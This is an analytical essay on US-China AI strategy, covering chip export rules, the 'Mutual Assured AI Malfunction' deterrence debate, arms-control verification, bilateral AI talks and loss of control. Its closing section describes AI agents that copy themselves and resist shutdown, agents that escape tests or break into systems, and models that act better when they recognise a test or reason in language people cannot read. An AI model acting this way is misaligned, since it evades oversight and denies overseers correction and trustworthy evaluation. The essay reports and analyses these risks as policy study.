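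A second rule, in force since 19 November, targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

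The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are especially likely to pass chips on. Its stated purpose is to "undermine the ability" of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. This is the argument for denial, and it came ten months after the government had moved to allow sales.

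The administration is also split. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

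China's government then upset both plans. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and in November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne cites reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

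This is a serious problem for the dependence argument, which works only if China accepts dependence. It does not fully support the case for denial either. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could do the work of more than seven data centres like Horinger, or of about half of Colossus 2. Beijing could let them in whenever it needed them, and several large Chinese companies have already obtained about 10,000 each.

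Trump has suggested a compromise that would keep China about a generation behind. *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports that he would permit Blackwell sales in two or three years, once Nvidia has a better chip. If chip performance doubles every two years, a three-year-old design is about a third as fast as the newest one. China could make up the difference by buying nearly three times as many chips and using more electricity, so a limit on quantity, like the one in the January rule, would matter as much as the delay.

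It is harder to say which policy is better for peace than which gives the longer lead. Denying China chips probably lengthens the American lead, but it also gives China more reason to fear falling permanently behind. If China can buy H200s, the lead shrinks, but China has more to lose from a war over Taiwan, where the chip manufacturer TSMC makes them. The planner would want to know how many chips Huawei could make without American competition, and the negotiator how China's leaders would behave if they thought they could never catch up.

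### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, starts from that fear of never catching up. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that one country's superintelligence would threaten every other country's survival, because its makers could either lose control and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarises how the first country to build superintelligence might dominate the others. It would use the superintelligence to make still better AI, improve its cyber forces and speed up military research, until even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist.

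Hendrycks and his co-authors think other states would threaten to sabotage such a project before it succeeded. The methods range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying equipment. If each country expects the other to respond this way, neither makes the attempt. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that under MAIM, a country that threatens rivals' projects also has to restrain its own.

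The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a saboteur, unlike a government retaliating for a nuclear attack, has to act on a forecast. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that states would threaten to sabotage dangerous projects "preemptively". Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, call it preventive sabotage, which is more accurate because the saboteur relies on a forecast.

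Rivals also have to give up much more under MAIM than under mutual assured destruction, which only required them not to attack. They must forgo building something that could make them rich and safe, so the threat behind MAIM has to be more convincing.

### Can a state see its rival's project?

Threatening a rival's AI projects does not work if the rival can hide what it is building. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the proposal understates how hard reliable observation is. Evidence from 2026 supports him. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computing power at Horinger is about four times its lowest, and outsiders could not establish whether November's codebreaking rumours were true, even for American companies.

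Spies inside the laboratories would see more than satellites, but they would also raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that China is close to a forbidden system. American intelligence would detect the threat 80 percent of the time when it was real, and would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it was not. Over 1,000 years, there would be 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. A president who acted on every alarm would attack a harmless project about seven times out of ten, but waiting for proof might mean acting too late.

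The June memorandum tells American intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI, which should help the United States see Chinese projects. It also tells agencies to help American companies vet their staff and protect their data centres. Those are sensible precautions against theft, but they make it harder for China to check that an American project is harmless.

### Is the forbidden threshold clear?

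A state also has to know which projects would provoke sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, considers MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Clearer lines tend to be less useful. For instance, the two countries could forbid data centres with more than a million chips and roughly check compliance by satellite. But a better method, like the one Claude found against HAWK, might make a much smaller data centre dangerous.

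Alternatively, they could forbid AI that improves itself without human help, which is closer to what Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. But laboratories hand research over to AI gradually. A Chinese official watching from outside could not tell whether an American company had automated 60 percent of its research or 90 percent, and the company might not know either.

Defenders of MAIM can point out that nuclear deterrence worked despite vague thresholds. American presidents never specified exactly which Soviet move against West Berlin would start a nuclear war, and the doubt probably made Moscow more careful. But Soviet commanders would have known that they were sending tanks into the city. A laboratory could cross an AI threshold by accident, because its researchers do not know exactly what a new system can do until they have trained it.

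### Would sabotage work?

Sabotage would probably slow an AI project rather than stop it. If each attack delays a project by two months and a rival carries out two attacks a year, the project loses four months in every twelve, so three years of work takes four and a half. Destroying a data centre would cause a longer delay, but copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive.

*Superintelligence Strategy*'s critics and sympathisers draw different conclusions from this. MIRI doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress, so it doubts that the threat is credible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI permanently, but presents mutual slowing as better than a race. An extra year and a half is worth having if safety research needs time, but a delay is not enough if China needs an assurance that the United States will never dominate it.

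A worked example shows how reliable the threat would have to be. Suppose obeying the rule is worth 50 to a state, completing the forbidden project is worth 100, and the state is left with 30 if the project is sabotaged. If the rival stops the project with probability *r*, starting it is worth 100 − 70*r* on average. Obeying is better only when *r* is above 5/7, about 71 percent. To stop the project, the rival has to notice it, decide to act, and succeed. The table treats those three steps as equally likely and shows what happens when the prize is ten times larger.

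| Chance of each step | Chance of stopping the project | Value of starting if the prize is 100 | Value of starting if the prize is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 64 | 503 |
| 90% | 73% | 49 | 293 |
| 99% | 97% | 32 | 59 |

With the smaller prize, the threat barely works at 90 percent and fails at 80. With the larger one, it fails even at 99 percent, because 59 is still more than 50. This is one way to understand MIRI's complaint that immense stakes and uncertainty make MAIM's deterrence volatile. Two officials who differ only on the value of superintelligence could disagree about whether the threat would restrain anyone.

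*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes the stronger claim that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. The example suggests that this claim is too strong. When the prize is 100 and each step is 90 percent likely, both states do best by obeying the rule as long as the threat remains. But a small change in either side's estimates removes this equilibrium.

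Better security would weaken the threat further. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the June memorandum directs agencies to guard advanced models and the data centres that run them. If American companies become very hard to hack or infiltrate, China will have fewer covert ways to interfere. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike remains, which would be dangerously unstable. So by protecting its lead with ordinary security measures, the United States could leave China to choose between accepting that lead and launching a missile strike on American soil.

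### Would the fight stay limited?

Mild sabotage is safer than a missile strike but frightens a rival less. In the example, suppose that being caught risks war and leaves the state with −50 instead of 30. The threat then works whenever the chance of stopping the project exceeds one in three. A harsher threat can make up for poor intelligence and unreliable sabotage, but any mistake then does far more harm. A government might also hesitate to carry out such a threat, which lowers the chance that it acts.

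Mueller points out that some attacks are hard to trace. This explains why a government might try secret sabotage, but it also means the victim may not know whom to blame or what would make the attacks stop. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. An American laboratory that lost a month's work to faulty equipment might suspect China, and the United States might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

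Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise that governments would have to work to maintain MAIM. They want governments to announce in advance how they would respond to particular steps, let each other see some of what happens in their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. Building far from cities would limit deaths in an attack, but companies are already building in them. Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis, which has about 600,000 people.

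In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They say states would be tempted to sabotage a rival's projects whether or not anyone wrote a theory about it, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. MIRI expects MAIM to fail but agrees that states will not stay passive. The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger of sabotage would disappear if people stopped discussing it, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would work.

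It also makes MAIM look less like an alternative to cooperation, because two governments that could agree on a forbidden threshold and open their data centres to each other would already have much of what an arms control agreement needs. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would start from mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller would concentrate on avoiding disaster whether or not the United States wins the race. Threats still have a practical advantage, because a government can make them without its rival's consent. But if the rival cannot tell which project would trigger an attack, it may protect all of them and prepare to strike back.

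## Keeping the peace through restraint, resilience and arms control

Some strategists want to keep the peace no matter which country is ahead in AI. A government could promise not to attack a rival's AI projects, prepare its own country to survive a rival's lead, or sign an agreement that slows both countries down. It could also do all three, though some ways of preparing for an attack would make it harder to verify that both countries are following an agreement.

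### A promise not to attack

Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, offers mutual restraint as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. He wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would make this commitment official doctrine, be open about its posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate China. The two governments could work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.

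The promise is one of four parts of a package Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States would also gather much more intelligence on foreign AI, which he expects to matter more than reports on rival armies. It would keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and it would make the whole country better able to absorb harm from AI. He considers this last part the most important.

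The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Suppose AI far surpasses people at software in 2028, at designing materials in 2032 and at biology in 2038. China would then have four years to respond to the first advance before the second arrived, and would never reach a month in which it had to either attack or submit. The results of 2026 support the claim that progress is uneven better than the claim that it is slow.

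Leaders also have to believe that progress is gradual. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on Chinese official thinking, Chinese experts do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. They expect a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr concedes that this could change if one profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

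Even if leaders on both sides see AI this way, each side may gain by breaking its promise. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both do. Mazarr accepts that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

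His reply depends on the fourth part of the plan, and an example with made-up numbers shows why. Each country earns 10 from its AI if nobody interferes. A successful act of sabotage takes 7 from the victim and is worth 4 to the saboteur, because its rival is now weaker. The saboteur also loses 2 on every attempt, through money spent, spies exposed and the risk of retaliation. If sabotage always works, each country gains 2 by attacking, so both attack and end up with 5 instead of 10. If better security brings the chance of success below half, the attacker loses more than it gains on average. Both countries then do best by leaving each other alone, so keeping the promise is in their interest.

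If sabotage by cyberattack cost 0.2 instead of 2, this result would hold only if defenders kept the attack's chance of success below 5 percent. That would be hard if AI favours cyber attackers, as many security professionals expect.

Restraint would also require a change in declared American goals. Mazarr wants the United States to stay even in AI progress, but the June memorandum promises a decisive advantage. Given that goal, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that an American pledge not to attack would last.

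### Surviving a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller rely less on a rival's good behaviour. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, the government would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is for the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open even if another country reaches AGI first, without slowing American progress.

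In nuclear strategy, a country has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and retaliate. In the early 1950s, the United States could not count on its bombers surviving, because many of them shared a few exposed bases and a surprise raid might have destroyed them on the ground. A country whose weapons are that exposed has a reason to launch first in a crisis.

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) describes how American strategists divided nuclear weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an enemy who found a weakness in one would still face the others. The Soviet Union also built forces that could survive an attack. By 1962, American intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. Both superpowers kept looking for a way out of this mutual vulnerability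 but never found one. A technical lead was then worth much less, because it could not protect the leading country's own cities.

Having a variety of backups protects a country only if they do not fail together. If a rival has an independent 10 percent chance of defeating each of the three kinds of nuclear weapon, it has a 0.1 percent chance of defeating all three. But if all three receive their orders through the same type of encryption, an AI that broke it might disable them together. A 2 percent chance of that would be 20 times as high. A government that wanted to withstand a rival's AI lead would therefore have to search for anything its backups have in common.

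The same reasoning applies to the AI industry. If a country keeps all its computing power in five data centres, an attacker who can disable five sites can disable all of it. If the country spreads the same chips evenly over fifty sites, the same attack disables only a tenth, though training one large model across distant sites is slower and harder. Mazarr would also protect power and water systems, train the population, and practise running essential services when computers fail. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive AI strategy, which would give planners as much reason to want it as negotiators have.

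The strategy works only if a country can repair or replace what it loses about as fast as a rival's AI finds new ways to do harm. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, argues that a country without a comparable AI base could not keep up. Nuclear weapons would give it time to build tougher retaliatory forces, but it would build them too slowly and eventually lose its power.

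Suppose the leader learns to defeat one kind of nuclear weapon every four years, and the follower needs ten years to replace each kind it loses. A follower that starts with three kinds has none left after twelve years. Its first replacement arrives in year fourteen, so the follower is defenceless for two years.

This is a serious problem for a country that has fallen far behind, but the United States has more AI computing power than any rival, and the strategy would not slow American progress. A follower can also start on replacements before it loses anything. Crude forms of retaliation are cheap, and the ones Fearon suggests, submarines in lakes and smuggled bombs, would not need the latest AI.

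China is in a weaker position because it is short of AI chips. If it could not survive an American lead, it would still have a reason to attack early, however well the United States had prepared. Resilience therefore keeps the peace best when both countries have it, so Washington would have to accept a China it could not cripple. The negotiator would probably welcome this, while the planner might see it as throwing away an advantage.

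The superpowers accepted something similar in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. According to Kissinger and Allison, they limited their missile defences so that neither would feel pressure to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller's proposal to counter AI-enabled weapons could run into the same difficulty. A defence against small drones would not threaten any country's ability to retaliate, but one that stopped Chinese nuclear missiles would take away China's ability to retaliate, which is what makes an American lead tolerable to Beijing.

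### What inspectors would have to count

An agreement to limit AI or slow it down requires more of a government than a promise or a repair programme does. The government has to give up something valuable, let foreigners check that it has done so, and be confident that its rival has done the same. How hard it is to gain that confidence depends on what the agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors could check | How a government could cheat |
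|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales and serial numbers | Smuggle chips or build a secret factory |
| Data centres | Buildings, power supply and cooling | Spread the chips over many ordinary buildings |
| Training runs | Records of what the chips computed | Split up a run or label it as something else |
| Uses | Software and records inside ministries and armed forces | Show inspectors one system and use another |

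Chips are the easiest to count because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Analysts can find large data centres in satellite images and roughly estimate their capacity. Inspectors would need access to the chips themselves to learn what they are doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The owner would keep records showing which training run produced each snapshot, and inspectors would check the snapshots against those records.

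Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick chips at random, the chance that they miss the run after checking *n* chips is about 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about 5 percent after 300 chips. This works only for declared chips, and only if nobody has tampered with the snapshots.

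How AI is used is much harder to check. The same general AI system, running on the same chips, can schedule fuel deliveries or plan an air campaign. To tell the difference, American and Chinese inspectors would have to read the records of each other's militaries, which neither government is likely to allow.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explained this difficulty in a 2023 article. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without learning other military secrets. This is hardest when, as with AI, military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces.

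Nuclear weapons inspectors could at least rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one, the SS-20, and allowed the other, the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

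No instrument can do this for AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that researchers cannot yet look inside a model and produce evidence that all experts would accept of what it will do. A model is also much easier to copy than a missile. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive if each parameter takes up one byte. A government could therefore delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy.

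Some measures that make a country resilient would make arms control harder to verify. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that no single attack could destroy it, but inspectors would then struggle to find the chips. Cold War submarines also hid at sea, but the other side could count them in port. Governments might similarly count chips as they leave the factory and let the owners hide them afterwards. This would verify how many chips a country had, but not what it did with them.

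### How much cheating an agreement could survive

An agreement can be useful even if some violations go undetected. American officials in the 1980s asked whether they could detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. By this standard, a country could safely miss a rival's small secret project if the project would take so long to matter militarily that the country could still detect it and respond.

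Suppose a forbidden training run would take three months on all of a country's advanced chips. If the country could hide only 5 percent of them, the run would take five years, and inspectors would have that long to notice. But AI methods improve, and if researchers halved the required computing power every year, a government that waited three years before starting could finish the run on its hidden chips in seven and a half months. The two sides would have to keep tightening the limits, and each change could require another difficult negotiation.

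Kissinger and Allison warn that AI advances too fast for the lengthy talks that produced nuclear treaties. They also point out that private companies lead its development, so governments would be bargaining over work they do not fully control. Their deeper objection to stopping AI altogether is that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. In 1946, the United States proposed handing all nuclear weapons to an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison think calls to pause or ban AI development repeat proposals like this one.

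The best reply also comes from their own history. The superpowers kept nuclear technology, but they stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere and limited their missile launchers and missile defences. They informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, which made later agreements easier to check. An AI agreement could also leave most of the technology alone and forbid a few especially dangerous steps, such as training runs above a certain size without safety tests. Such limits are more realistic than a ban, but they would not reassure a government that feared falling behind under them.

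Arms control has also weakened even where weapons are easy to count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which make each side more open without limiting what it can build. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, would also begin with voluntary steps, such as better information security and measures to keep AI capabilities away from rogue actors. These steps are easier to take because they don't require either country to trust the other with its survival, but that also means they do less to slow a race.

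### Slowing down alone

In 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to control how fast the most capable AI systems advance. Someone can support developing such tools without wanting to use them yet.

Anthropic has since tried slowing down by itself. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

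The estimate is so much shorter than the delay partly because other companies keep working. The world faces a dangerous capability as soon as any company reaches it, so if the leader waits six weeks and the next company is three days behind, the world gains three days. A company that is not in the lead could stop for a year without changing when the capability arrives.

A pause by every American company would gain more time. The gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public American models suggests that a Chinese laboratory that kept up its pace would catch up in about three months. It could take longer, because American companies have stronger models they have not released and Chinese developers learn from the ones they have released. A longer delay would require China to slow down too, and each government would need a way to check on the other.

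Anthropic's decision has benefits beyond the few days gained. The company has six weeks to make its systems harder to steal and to work on how they behave, which could matter more than the date of the next model. The delay also shows that a leading developer can choose to wait, but others may not follow, and a competitor could use the time to win Anthropic's customers.

### What China has asked for

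China could reject a policy even if every American expert agreed on it. Its official documents are the best public evidence of which agreements it might sign, though they show what Beijing wants the world to hear, which may differ from what its leaders say in private.

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations arms control conference, urging countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply of AI technology. American chip controls are an obvious target. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the official Chinese account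 in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

These positions suit a country with fewer chips. A rule against seeking absolute advantage would barely constrain China while it is behind, but it would require the United States to abandon its declared goal. China is also building its own AI weapons. Quaranto notes that at a military exercise in 2025 it displayed four-legged robots that can fire guns. This doesn't prove that Beijing is insincere, but an American negotiator would want to know whether China would still support the rule if it took the lead.

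Chinese scholars have shown interest in cooperation. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary on Trump's visit to Beijing in May, called the long-term prospects for working together on AI promising. Two months earlier, the university had published a Chinese translation of a RAND report on AGI strategy. Yuan (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, explains that the editors were most struck by RAND's argument that both countries want to avoid futures in which they lose their "capacity for self-determination". This is a good starting point for talks, since neither government wants to be controlled by the other or by an AI. But the argument is so general that a Chinese strategist could use it to support either limits on AI or a crash programme to escape American dominance.

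Each side has also portrayed the other as negotiating from weakness. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading. A government that believes its rival is negotiating from weakness has little reason to make large concessions.

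### Where the talks stand

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. American strategists usually apply the term to military forces, whereas China's account of the November meeting applies it to the whole relationship and includes a warning about Taiwan. Beijing might therefore treat American support for Taiwan as a breach of strategic stability even if it had no effect on either side's nuclear forces.

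Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials thought the dialogue would be useful even without an agreement, because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China could learn about the United States in the same way. Learning more would help if each side had overestimated the other's progress, but it could alarm a government that had underestimated its rival's.

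The talks produced their first concrete results during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

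The two governments even name the dialogue differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), while the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. More importantly, the White House announcement did not define an incident. For instance, it would have been unclear whether Washington had to tell Beijing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an platform people use worldwide, in July.

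A working communication channel between governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and shut down an American port. Washington might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. If Beijing warned it about the escape, Washington could instead ask the company for records and help the port recover. But a government that had attacked on purpose could also send a warning and blame a runaway agent, so the warning would need to include evidence that the other side could check.

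The channel was still unfinished in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent gave no start date or details of how alerts would work. He said the governments also planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that neither country committed to slowing AI development.

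American officials want to limit how far the talks go. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the November summit in Shenzhen, while Xi called for coordination on safety. These positions are compatible with an arrangement between the two countries alone. Respondents to the CFR survey chose that route to a binding framework most often.

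According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said after the summit that both leaders wanted people involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In his view, competition would not affect the agreement. That is plausible for a rule that requires little of either side, but much less plausible for a limit on training runs, which would directly affect who leads.

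Negotiators have also avoided chip export controls, the issue that most affects the balance. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the September talks on the alert system left them out. Omitting them probably made it easier to agree on a channel, but the number of chips each country has is also the easiest thing for an AI agreement to limit. Washington tightened its controls again in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

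## Losing control of AI, and how much risk is acceptable

An alert channel between Washington and Beijing would be most useful when an AI system does damage that neither government ordered. *Loss of control* means AI acting outside effective human direction. It can happen suddenly, for example if an agent copies itself onto outside computers and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down.

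People can also lose control of AI gradually. A supply command might let AI choose suppliers one year, set stock levels the next, and approve its own changes the year after, until no officer remembers how to do the work by hand. One respondent to the IST survey worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". AI companies could lose control of their own research in a similar way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned senators about companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

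People use "loss of control" loosely, so two officials who both call it likely may be thinking of very different events. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that a bill in Congress defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, a definition that could cover a brief accident. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, includes terrorists who use AI to make weapons, which is misuse by people.

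### An opponent that nobody can threaten

Security planners usually start with human adversaries and ask what they want and fear. Generous and colleagues call uncontrolled AI a "blind spot" in this approach. Deterrence only works on an opponent that can recognise a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. An AI system running on thousands of hijacked computers would have no capital city to bomb, and it might not care about anything else a government could threaten.

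This argument concerns an extreme case, and Generous and colleagues accept that it may be unlikely soon. Governments can still deter the people who build AI. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, proposed making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Liability would not stop a runaway system, but it would give companies a reason to prevent one. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that criminal laws usually depend on proving human intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acts by itself. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents kill people or damage critical infrastructure.

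Military testing has a related weakness. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes how a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error through a program's written rules, but a modern AI model's behaviour comes from training instead, and the model may learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the agent still headed for the right-hand end.

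Making an AI system more capable usually helps if the system is unreliable, but can make things worse if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its makers did not intend. A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets would become better at hitting them. Tests may miss misalignment because models tend to behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In some alignment tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. Armed forces also want AI that will deceive an enemy but never its own commanders, which is harder to train than plain honesty.

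Generous and colleagues propose monitoring for uncontrolled AI, studying it on a machine cut off from outside networks, and preparing dedicated response teams. They would also stop training AI on the practices that defenders use to detect malicious behaviour. Governments prepare in much the same way for epidemics and dam failures, which also can't be deterred. Emergency planning therefore suits loss of control better than deterrence does, but experts who focus on rival states tend to pay it less attention.

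### Why some experts rank it low

IST's respondents were far more likely to put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats than the gradual handover of decisions to AI. Some thought true loss of control was fairly unlikely, or that people could still manage systems that have no will of their own. Others thought the industry had exaggerated what current AI can do.

Officials must also divide limited money among several dangers, and human attackers are already using AI. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told the senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker's AI quickly tried thousands of password combinations on the network, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) reports that other experts think established security measures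 can largely control the threat from AI agents.

A good password works whether a person or an AI is guessing it, so this is a sensible argument for fixing ordinary weaknesses first. It applies much less to gradual loss of control, because the supply command in the earlier example gave its AI the passwords.

### How likely, and with how much warning

IST asked respondents for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent. But few answers were close to the median. The middle half ranged from 15 to 75 percent and clustered towards the two ends of that range.

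Some of the spread may come from respondents understanding the question differently. Someone who counts any agent that escapes a test for a few days as a loss of control should give a very high number, while someone who counts only AI that nobody can ever shut down might say 5 percent.

Respondents were much less worried about an outright catastrophe. Only 26 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance lower, typically between 1 and 5 percent, and a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many respondents apparently think people could lose control of some AI without millions dying.

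Respondents also split evenly on whether there would be reliable warning signs that an AGI-like system was coming, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. Only 5 percent were very confident. In their foreword, Reiner and Shanahan treat the answers as a disagreement about whether anyone would see a loss of control before it mattered. That is a different question, because a laboratory might announce AGI a year in advance and still fail to notice that it was losing control of a system.

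Reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works can give people warning of a loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language that people could not fully understand. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

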